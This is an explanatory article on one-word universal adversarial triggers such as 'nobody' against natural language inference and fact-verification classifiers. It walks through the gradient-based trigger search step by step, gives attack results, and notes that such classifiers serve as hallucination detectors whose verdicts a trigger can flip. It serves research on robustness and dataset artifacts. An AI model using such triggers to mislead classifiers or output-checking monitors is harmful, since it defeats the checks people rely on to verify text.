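# Negation words as triggers against inference and fact-checking models: fooled model or changed meaning?

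## The two tasks and the one-word attack

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. A system labels the pair "entailment" if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the reader should reject it, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the question open. In fact verification, a related task, the system receives a claim, searches a large collection of documents for evidence, and decides whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to tell.

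Researchers train classifiers for both tasks on large datasets of examples that people wrote and labelled. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed that putting the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis could make an NLI classifier predict "contradiction" for nearly every pair that the dataset labels "entailment". Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found that words like "none" have much the same effect on a fact-checking model. The meaning of these results is disputed because "nobody" and "none" are negation words, and negation is an ordinary way to make a true sentence false.

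### Where the examples and labels come from

The best-known version of the attack uses SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used photo captions as premises and paid about 2,500 crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions, one for each label: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

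The instructions gave workers an example of each label, all based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", since dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may be fully grown and the caption mentions no stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

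That last label rests on a convention. If the pets on the couch were some other pair of dogs, both sentences could be true. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific and another about a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. They had both sentences in a pair describe a single scene, so that a worker could assume the dog in the caption was the dog in the photo. For roughly a tenth of the corpus, including all the pairs reserved for testing, four people besides the writer then chose a label for each finished pair. The gold label, which researchers use to score classifiers, is whatever at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. A gold label in SNLI is therefore a majority judgement about the exact text those people read.

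Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the exercise with more varied premises in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their corpus, MultiNLI (often MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Crowd workers again wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Negation words appear under more than one label. For example, one premise concerns 8 million dollars in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis that the money was "still not enough to solve the problem" is labelled neutral. Another premise is that someone noticed something and it was really funny, and the hypothesis "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all" is labelled a contradiction.

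The standard dataset for fact verification is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them by paraphrase, negation or substitution, or by making them more general or more specific. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then searched Wikipedia for evidence and marked each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info".

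Their guidelines give an example of each label. The claim that Samuel L. Jackson was in the third Die Hard film is supported, because Wikipedia lists Die Hard 3 among his films. A sentence stating that Schindler's List won seven Academy Awards refutes the claim "Schindler's List received no awards," which would be true without the word "no." "Shakira is Canadian" is labeled "not enough info" even when the annotator has found a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships and Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world.

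Fact verification differs from NLI mainly because the system must first find its premise, while an NLI system is given one. Once the system has the evidence, the remaining step is NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. This is why Thorne and colleagues could use an existing NLI model for that step in their baseline system, and why an attack on one task carries over to the other.

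### What a classifier receives and returns

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that most of the classifiers in this dispute follow. BERT is a neural network that first learns general patterns of English by filling in hidden words across billions of words of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled pairs from one task.

The classifier receives the premise and the hypothesis as a single string, with a special marker at the front and another between the two sentences. The network turns every piece of the string into a vector of numbers and revises those vectors layer by layer, each in the light of all the others, so that words in the hypothesis can affect how the network represents words in the premise and the reverse. At the top it keeps only the vector *C* that belongs to the opening marker. It multiplies *C* by a matrix *W* that has one row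 per label, and a softmax function turns the three resulting scores into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ)

The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. Fine-tuning adjusts *W* and every other parameter to raise the probability of the gold label on the training pairs. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI this way.

The three probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier cannot reject its input as garbled. Even a string that is not an English sentence gets one of the three labels. The labelled pairs are the only definition of the task that fine-tuning supplies, and they do not cover hypotheses with a stray word at the front, because crowd workers did not write hypotheses like that.

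General-purpose language models have since caught up with such classifiers at this task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured 89.3% on MultiNLI for the open model OLMo 3 32B, prompted without fine-tuning, and 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close successor of BERT. But the small classifiers are still used, now often to check what the large models write. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting hallucinations (statements a language model has made up), includes a detector that uses a RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI to compare each sentence of an answer with other answers sampled from the same model. A high average probability of "contradiction" is the warning signal. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the probability of "entailment" from a similar classifier. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*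 (2026) finds the passages of a source document that most strongly entail and most strongly contradict a claim, then subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. In each of these designs, a word that changes the classifier's probabilities also changes the verdict on the text.

### Adversarial examples and the condition they depend on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. The idea comes from work on images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people could hardly see could make a network misclassify a picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such inputs as the result of small, worst-case changes that lead a model to give a wrong answer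 with high confidence.

Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the correct label for the edited input. This is easy to overlook with pictures, because a picture of a dog with an invisible change is still a picture of a dog, and any new label is a mistake. Let *y*(*x*) be the correct label for an input *x*, the one a careful reader would give, and let *f*(*x*) be the model's prediction. If someone edits *x* into *x*′, the model is wrong on the new input when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*′). Attack experiments usually count how often *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*) instead, because the dataset provides *y*(*x*). The two counts are guaranteed to agree only if the edit is label-preserving, meaning that *y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*). An edit that changes the correct label is a meaning flip, and a changed prediction after a meaning flip may be correct.

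Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that readers generally notice even one altered character in a text, and that a small edit can have any effect on its meaning. Their example is a translation system that receives "he's very friendly" in place of "he's very adversarial". The translation should change, but an evaluation that ignores meaning would record a successful attack. They therefore require that the edit preserve the meaning of the input while severely degrading the output.

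The requirement that a text attack preserve meaning is widely shared, though worded with differing care. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, includes it in the definition of an attack. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, requires only that the altered input be similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. That can be a loose test, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing about as few words as an edit can. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), on the examples people put in prompts, changes "I can say" to "I can't say" in a favourable film review and also changes the label from positive to negative. It keeps the old label only for edits that leave the answer as it was.

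Wallace and colleagues define adversarial attacks as modifications that cause models to make errors. Under that definition, too, a modification counts as an attack only if the new prediction is an error.

### "Nobody a woman makes a purchase"

Verma and Agarwal (2024) give an example of the difficulty in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. One of their pairs has the premise "A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor" and a hypothesis saying that a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside. Buying food is making a purchase and a street vendor is outside, so the gold label is entailment, which ELECTRA predicted.

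Verma and Agarwal then added the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis, making it "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". They had found the word with an automatic search for universal triggers, which are words or short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to almost any input. They left the premise unchanged, and the model's prediction changed to contradiction. The gold label in their table is still entailment, so the new prediction counts as a misclassification.

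But the people who chose "entailment" had read a hypothesis without "nobody" in it. The new string is ungrammatical, so readers have to decide what it was meant to say. A reader who skips "nobody" as a slip will still say entailment, while one who takes it as a denial, roughly that nobody makes a purchase from a vendor outside, will say contradiction, as ELECTRA did. The literature contains three answers to the question of which is wrong, the classifier or the label.

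- Wallace and colleagues take the classifier to be wrong: it has picked up an association between "nobody" and "contradiction" from biased training data, and the trigger exploits it.
- Atanasova and colleagues, writing about "none" in front of a supported claim, take the old label to be wrong: the added word changes the meaning so much that "refuted" is now the correct answer.
- Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, hold that a negation word is evidence any competent reader must use but is not enough to fix the label, so that a classifier goes wrong when it relies on the word and neglects the rest of the text.

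In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, adding "nobody" lowered one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%, measured against the original labels. The meaning of this drop depends on whether the word changes the correct labels. If it leaves them unchanged, the classifier failed almost completely. If it turns every pair into a contradiction, even a perfect classifier would score zero, so the result is no evidence of fragility. If it changes the correct label for only some pairs, say 60%, the best possible score is 40%, and only the shortfall below that counts against the classifier.

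The same uncertainty applies to attempts to fix the models. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 pairs, half of them with trigger words in front of the hypothesis. Accuracy on attacked entailment pairs rose from 25.78% to 90.13%, while accuracy on untouched entailment pairs fell from 90.23% to 88.92%. If the labels on the attacked pairs were right, the training fixed a flaw with little loss of accuracy on the untouched pairs, but if they were wrong, it trained the classifier to ignore the word "nobody". A hallucination detector built on such a classifier could accept the sentence "Nobody was hurt in the fire" when the source document lists the injured.

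## The view that the model has been fooled

The oldest and still most common interpretation of the attack is that the classifier reacts to the word "nobody" instead of comparing the two sentences. Wallace and colleagues argued this in 2019, using models that are now long out of date.

The argument for this view starts from the trigger's universality. An edit tailored to one input may exploit some peculiarity of that input, but a word that works on thousands of unrelated pairs can only exploit a pattern that the model applies everywhere. Wallace and colleagues therefore present triggers as a way to analyse models as well as a security risk. If one word determines the answer for nearly every premise, the model is no longer judging how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

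### How the search works

The attacker chooses a target label *ỹ*, say contradiction, and a set of pairs with some other label, say entailment. The aim is to find the trigger *t* that makes the target label as probable as possible on average:

*t*\* = arg minₜ 𝔼ₓ [ −log *p*(*ỹ* | *t*; *x*) ]

Here *x* is a pair from the dataset, and *t*; *x* is the same pair with the trigger *t* in front of the hypothesis. *p* is the probability the model gives the target label. The loss, −log *p*, is zero when the model is certain of the target label and grows as *p* falls. 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs. The formula does not refer to the correct label of the edited pair, so the search does not distinguish between a word that lowers the loss by misleading the model and one that lowers it by making the target label true.

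Running the model on every pair with every word in its vocabulary would be slow. Wallace and colleagues therefore adapted HotFlip, a method from 2018 that uses gradients to estimate what a replacement word would do. For SNLI the search goes as follows:

1. Put the word "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of pairs.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss at the trigger's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Average this gradient over the batch to get *g*, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
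3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding *e*′, compute the dot product (*e*′ − *e*)ᵀ*g*, where *e* is the embedding of the current trigger. The result estimates how much the loss would change if that word took the trigger's place.
4. Keep the 40 words with the lowest estimates, run the model with each of them, and adopt the word with the lowest measured loss.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new trigger and another batch, and stop when the trigger no longer changes.

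To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the embedding of "the" is (1, 1), and the batch contains two entailment pairs. Their gradients are (−0.6, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3), so the average, *g*, is (−0.4, 0.2). The vocabulary has four other words.

| Word | Embedding *e*′ | *e*′ − *e* | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | −1.0 |
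| nobody | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | −0.6 |
| cats | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.4 |
| outdoors | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | +0.6 |

If the search keeps the best two candidates, it now runs the model with "sleeping" and with "nobody". Suppose the loss with "the" was 2.5 (a probability of about 8% for contradiction), and the estimated losses are 1.5 for "sleeping" and 1.9 for "nobody". These estimates assume that the loss changes in a straight line, but it usually curves between one word and another. Measured directly, the loss might be 0.7 for "sleeping" (a probability of about 50%) and 0.2 for "nobody" (about 82%). The search then picks "nobody", although its estimated loss was higher. In a related experiment on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates directly improved the attack greatly.

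### What one word did to three models

In the SNLI experiment, Wallace and colleagues attacked ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) and a decomposable attention (DA) model at once by averaging their gradients. Both classifiers used GloVe embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. To test whether the triggers would transfer, they used a third classifier that they had left out of the search, a DA model with ELMo embeddings, which vary with the surrounding words. Overall accuracy was 86.8% for ESIM, 84.7% for DA with GloVe and 86.4% for DA with ELMo. They searched for triggers on the development pairs and measured the effect on the separate test pairs.

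The table gives each model's accuracy with some of the strongest triggers, and the answer that the DA model then gave most often.

| Original label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo | Most common DA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (none added) | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% | entailment, 89.46% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% | contradiction, 99.43% |
| Entailment | never | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% | contradiction, 95.90% |
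| Entailment | sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% | neutral, 94.19% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% | neutral, 98.40% |
| Neutral | (none added) | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% | neutral, 79.71% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% | contradiction, 91.54% |
| Neutral | sleeps | 4.57% | 14.82% | 22.34% | contradiction, 85.06% |
| Neutral | "none" | 5.96% | 17.52% | 15.41% | contradiction, 82.08% |
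| Contradiction | (none added) | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% | contradiction, 84.80% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% | contradiction, 70.93% |

(Anyone who checks the neutral rows against the original paper will find the entailment and neutral columns of its prediction breakdown apparently swapped. The breakdown lists 8.45% as the share of neutral pairs that the DA model calls entailment after "nobody", while the accuracy table gives the same figure as the share it still calls neutral. The contradiction shares are unaffected.)

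Besides wiping out entailment accuracy, "nobody" made the DA model label more than nine in ten neutral pairs as contradictions. A change of meaning is a harder explanation to defend for these errors than for the entailment errors, because a premise that leaves a statement open usually leaves its denial open too.

Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs. The five most effective triggers for these pairs lowered it by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for the DA model and 19 for the ELMo model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards predicting "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this bias, because the attacker has not seen the premise and so cannot add words from it. Another explanation, from Verma and Agarwal, is that many contradiction hypotheses already contain words strongly tied to their label, and adding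 one word in front cannot outweigh them.

Contradiction pairs resist one-word triggers partly because the triggers are so short. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of search with five words instead of one. The string "mammals tall beings interact near" cut ESIM's accuracy on contradiction pairs from 79.83% to 13.44%. Under either explanation, a high score on attacked contradiction pairs would not mean that the model had understood them.

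### Word counts predict which words work

Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. They ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) *p*(label) ) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word that occurs with only one of them has a PMI of roughly log 3, the highest possible value. Many rare words would reach that value by luck. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count, so that the top-ranked words are frequent and occur mostly with one label.

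"Nobody" ranked first among all words for association with the contradiction label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction, because of how crowd workers wrote false captions. The other contradiction triggers also ranked high, with "nothing" at the 99.96th percentile, "never" at the 99.72nd and "none" at the 97.11th.

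If the models have learned these counts, the counts alone should be enough to choose a trigger. Wallace and colleagues tested this by putting high-PMI words in front of entailment hypotheses without running the gradient search. The DA model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with access to the dataset but not the model could have lowered accuracy nearly as much as the gradient search did.

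The match between counts and triggers is looser for the other two labels. "Adoptive", a trigger towards neutral, is only at the 27th percentile for that label, and "conspicuous", a trigger towards entailment, is at the 22nd. PMI also doesn't show whether an association is misleading or sound. "Nobody" would score high for contradiction in any collection where people often contradict a caption by saying that no one is there, no matter how well a model trained on it understood the word.

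### Triggers that negate nothing

Much of the support for this view comes from triggers that are not negations. "Sad", "championship" and "sleeping" were among the strongest triggers the search returned, but they should have had little effect if the models were simply responding to a reversal of meaning. "Sleeps" turned more neutral pairs into contradictions (85.06%) than "none" (82.08%) or "nothing" (76.11%) did. The paper's best-known figure is a fall in entailment accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, and the 0.55% is the average of the three models' scores for "championship".

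"Cats" can be compared especially directly with "nobody", because Verma and Agarwal found that 96% of the SNLI hypotheses containing each word are contradictions. Both words are effective triggers. In one pair they print, the premise describes a youth kicking a ball and the hypothesis is "cats a funny human kicking". The trigger changed their classifier's label from neutral to contradiction, even though "cats" cannot grammatically negate the rest of the hypothesis.

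Whole phrases can have the same effect. Song and colleagues looked for triggers that read like natural English. They found that adding "he was jailed" before the hypothesis cut ESIM's entailment accuracy from 89.76% to 0.06%, and adding "a man stabbed his son" cut it to 0.03%.

These examples rule out reversal of meaning as a general explanation, but some of them still change the correct label. A reader could take "sad a woman makes a purchase" to mean that a sad woman makes a purchase. On that reading, if the premise does not mention her mood, the correct label is neutral, which is what the DA model predicted for 94% of the entailment pairs that began with "sad". "He was jailed" likewise adds a claim that hardly any photo caption supports. "Cats" and "tv" are better evidence that the model is making a mistake, because they are hard to read as adding or denying anything in particular.

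### Finding the words without any data

Someone with no examples can also recover the association with "nobody" from a trained model. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) replaced the real pairs in the search with text generated from the model. The method starts with a row of "the"s in place of each sentence and uses the same gradient estimate to swap in words that raise the model's confidence in one label. The resulting text, which the paper calls a class impression, is gibberish. One hypothesis that the model labels as entailed with high confidence begins "civilization va physical supersonic prohibits".

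About 400 of these impressions worked as well as 9,000 real pairs. Singla and colleagues searched over them and again found "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy on real entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. Without any further search, the same word cut the DA model's accuracy from 90.3% to 0.18%. When they then generated hypotheses without premises, the search returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which reduced both models' accuracy to below 1%.

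The result strengthens the case against the model in one respect. A string of unrelated words makes no statement for "nobody" to deny, so when the search over such strings settles on "nobody", the model is responding to the word itself. The experiment does not test whether that response is also right on real sentences. Word counts also explain only part of what the impressions contain. Singla and colleagues found some impression words with very high PMI, such as "sleeping" and "tv" for contradiction, but the average impression word was only at about the 70th percentile for its label.

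### Do the triggers work on other models?

The triggers also work on a model that wasn't used to find them, which suggests that they don't just exploit an accident of one model's training. Wallace and colleagues kept the ELMo model out of their search, but the triggers lowered its accuracy on entailment pairs by an average of 90.25 points, compared with 88.69 and 88.96 for the two models used in the search. All three models were trained on the same SNLI pairs, which fits the idea that the weakness comes from the data.

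Verma and Agarwal found their triggers with ESIM and applied them to a transformer, ELECTRA-small, where the effect was weaker but still large. Accuracy fell from 90.23% to about 26% on entailment pairs and from 86.70% to about 26% on neutral pairs, but only from 91.06% to 83.63% on contradiction pairs. They also ran a control that the 2019 experiment lacks, putting randomly chosen words in front of the hypothesis. Random words cut entailment accuracy to 71.20%, mostly because the model labeled those pairs neutral instead, and left neutral accuracy at 83.98%. Adding any stray word therefore accounts for about 19 of the 64 points that ELECTRA lost on entailment pairs, and the remaining 45 or so depend on which word is added.

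For the older models, effective triggers are easy to find. Song and colleagues drew 256 random three-word strings and kept the most damaging, without using gradients, which reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.36%. The gradient search also finds effective triggers, but its success on entailment pairs does not show that they are rare. A plausible explanation is that ESIM predicts entailment only when the premise seems to support every word of the hypothesis, so any of many unsupported words could change the prediction.

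A reimplementation by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, supports the same conclusion. Accuracy on SNLI entailment pairs fell from 90.96% to 0.12% with "mars", the word that the 2019 algorithm returned, and to 0.06% with "nobody", which came from a simpler method that takes one small step along the gradient and picks the nearest word. "Sisters", the most effective word in a random sample, reduced it to 0.6%. Accuracy on contradiction pairs again fell less, from 79.5% to between 60% and 67% under the two search methods and the random sample. "Spaghetti", which Arockiaraj and colleagues picked by hand, raised it to 89.7%.

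The 2026 figures from Arockiaraj and colleagues almost certainly describe ESIM, an old model, because the starting accuracies on all three labels equal those that Song and colleagues had reported for ESIM on SNLI's development pairs. They are therefore not evidence about current systems. Arockiaraj and colleagues report the accuracy after each attack but not the label the model switched to, so we can't tell whether "mars" and "nobody" push it towards the same answer.

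### The assumption about labels

Every accuracy figure in these experiments is calculated on the assumption that the original label is still correct after the edit. Wallace and colleagues did not make that assumption everywhere. In the same paper, when they attacked models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, they used a published word list to keep sentiment words out of the trigger. They explain that the search could otherwise return degenerate triggers such as "amazing" for a negative review. Adding "amazing" to the start of a review does make it more positive, so a model that changes its prediction in response has not obviously made a mistake.

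They did not exclude negation words in the SNLI experiment, and the search returned "nobody", "never", "nothing" and "none". Song and colleagues also excluded sentiment words for film reviews but allowed negation for SNLI, where one of their natural-sounding triggers against neutral pairs was "there is no".

Of the three, only Singla and colleagues give a reason for treating the tasks differently. A later experiment of theirs adds words from one label's impressions to examples of another, and in a footnote to it they state that sentiment words are bound to change a review's sentiment but that the same is not true of the words for SNLI. This is plausible for "zebras" and "monkeys", but for "nobody" it is the point in dispute, and they do not test it.

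*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) has the same difficulty. It gives the premise "A person is sleeping" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping", and warns that a model that depends on artifacts could be deceived by "nobody" into predicting contradiction without considering the premise. But contradiction is the correct label for that pair, so a model that had read both sentences carefully would give the same answer.

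## Why negation words came to mark one label

A crowd worker who has to write a false sentence about a photo can always deny part of its caption. The caption counts as true, so the denial counts as false, and the worker doesn't have to imagine anything else happening in the scene. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues traced the link between negation and contradiction to such shortcuts. In one of their SNLI examples, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker's false sentence is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In another, from their poster about the study, the caption mentions an older man in a red cap, and the false sentence is "Nobody wears a cap."

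Workers had standard methods for the other labels too. To write a true sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some", and to write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions probably suggested some of this, since the sample sentences mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick". But the sample contradiction, about pets sitting on a couch, contains no negation, so workers seem to have chosen negation on their own.

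Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, listed ten frequent words that predict the contradiction label in SNLI. Four of them deny that someone or something is there ("Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"), and three are about sleeping. Saying that someone is asleep also contradicts most of the captions, because they describe people doing things that a sleeping person is not doing. Poliak and colleagues point out that the task gave workers no reason to look for a subtler falsehood.

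### What a classifier can guess without the premise

If the wording of a hypothesis indicates its label, a classifier should be able to predict the label without the premise. Both 2018 studies tested this with hypothesis-only models, which are trained and tested on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and two-word phrases in a sentence. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in order.

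| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Negation accounts for only a small part of these scores, because negation words are rare. Gururangan and colleagues report that each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction appears in 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. In MultiNLI the highest share is 7.6%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* ranks fifteen phrases as most indicative of contradiction. Five are negations ("nobody is", "nobody has", "no one", "are no" and "is no"), and together they appear in at most about 3,800 of roughly 183,000 contradictions in the training data, or 2%.

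A word can therefore predict one label almost perfectly and still help classify very few examples. Because the word is rare, it can raise a test score only slightly, but an attacker can still exploit it by putting it in front of every hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested ordinary classifiers, which were given both sentences, on each group. ESIM, one of the models that the word "nobody" later pushed towards contradiction, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. The decomposable attention model scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on wording. The gap supports this, but both models still scored about twice what guessing would achieve on the hard pairs, whose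 wording had misled fastText, so they must have been getting something from the premise.

Individual labels can still be correct. "Nobody wears a cap", for example, does contradict a caption about a man in a cap. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the sample as a whole, which contains too many contradictions with negation words and too few true or undecided sentences with them. They also warn against simply deleting those contradictions. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in examples with the other two labels, and it would become a sign of those labels instead.

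### A worked calculation for "nobody"

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by PMI with 100 added to every count, the score that Wallace and colleagues later used to explain their triggers. With the addition, the joint probability of a word and a label becomes:

*p*(*w*, *l*) = ( count(*w*, *l*) + 100 ) / *T*

Here *w* is a word, *l* is a label and *T* is the sum of all the counts after the addition. The probabilities *p*(*w*) and *p*(*l*) come from the same enlarged counts. The table below gives the PMI of each word in a five-word vocabulary, using invented counts rather than counts from SNLI.

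| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction, raw counts | PMI with contradiction, 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 20 | 20 | 860 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| unicorn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| outdoors | 860 | 20 | 20 | −2.71 | −1.20 |
| tall | 20 | 860 | 20 | −2.71 | −1.20 |
| man | 3,003 | 3,003 | 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The raw counts total 11,709, split equally among the three labels. "Nobody" accounts for 900 of them, 860 in contradictions, so its raw PMI is log [ (860/11,709) / ( (900/11,709) × 1/3 ) ] = log 2.87 = 1.05, using natural logarithms. "Unicorn" occurs only three times but has a raw PMI of log 3 = 1.10, the highest value possible here.

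Adding 100 to each of the fifteen cells raises the total to 13,209 and leaves each label with a third of the total. "Nobody" now has 960 of its 1,200 counts under contradiction, so its PMI is log [ (960/13,209) / ( (1,200/13,209) × 1/3 ) ] = log 2.4 = 0.88. "Unicorn" has 103 of 303, barely more than a third, so its score drops to 0.02. The added counts act like imaginary examples spread evenly over the labels, and they pull a rare word's score toward zero more than a common word's.

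### Refuted claims in FEVER

The same pattern appears in FEVER, so careless crowd workers are not the whole explanation. Thorne and colleagues employed 50 native speakers of American English and had them trained for the job. One of the changes these annotators had to make to true claims was to negate them, which makes them false, so this step was bound to produce refuted claims containing negation. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the screen to highlight any rewrite that contained the word, to discourage its use.

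In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for the two-word phrases most closely tied to the "refuted" label. "Did not" still came first. Several other top phrases negate a claim without using "not", possibly because of the highlighting.

| Phrase | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
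| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| to be | 50% | 65% |

For comparison, refuted claims make up only about 20% of the training set and a third of the development set.

Schuster and colleagues ranked the phrases by local mutual information (LMI) instead of PMI:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log [ *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ]

The logarithm is the PMI, so LMI is PMI multiplied by how often the phrase and the label occur together. Schuster and colleagues wanted phrases that were both frequent and strongly associated with a label, and ranking by *p*(*l* | *w*) alone favours rare ones. In the invented corpus above, with raw counts, "nobody" has an LMI of 0.0734 × 1.05 = 0.077 and "unicorn" has about 0.0003, although "unicorn" has the higher PMI. But LMI can rank a very common phrase high when it indicates little about the label,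 which is how "to be" made the FEVER list. In SNLI, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, plain LMI ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions, and ranks "nobody is" sixth.

A BERT classifier given only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy on FEVER's three labels, where guessing would give 33.3%. The best system that also used evidence, NSMN, reached 69.7%. Some claims are implausible on their face, so Schuster and colleagues tested whether the claim-only score came from world knowledge. They trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which carry no such knowledge. It scored 57.3% and 54.1%, respectively, which suggests that most of the advantage over guessing comes from patterns in FEVER itself.

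The small gap between BERT and NSMN understates the value of evidence, partly because the systems of the time were limited. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa classifier scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% from claims with evidence. On FEVER, the wording of claims helps a good classifier, but the classifier does far better when it also has the evidence.

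### A test set in which wording predicts nothing

A negated claim can be true. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until the tennis player Simona Halep won one in July 2019. A fact-checking system should change its answer once the evidence includes that win, but it cannot do so if it relies only on the words "failed to".

To test for this, they built a symmetric test set. They took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second pair that states the contrary fact but has the same label. One original claim is "Aristotle spent time in Athens", with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", with invented evidence that he missed his chance to join and never went. Each claim is supported by its own evidence. Swapping the evidence gives two more pairs, in which the evidence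 refutes the claim. Each claim now appears once as supported and once as refuted, so "did not", like every other phrase, goes with each label exactly half the time.

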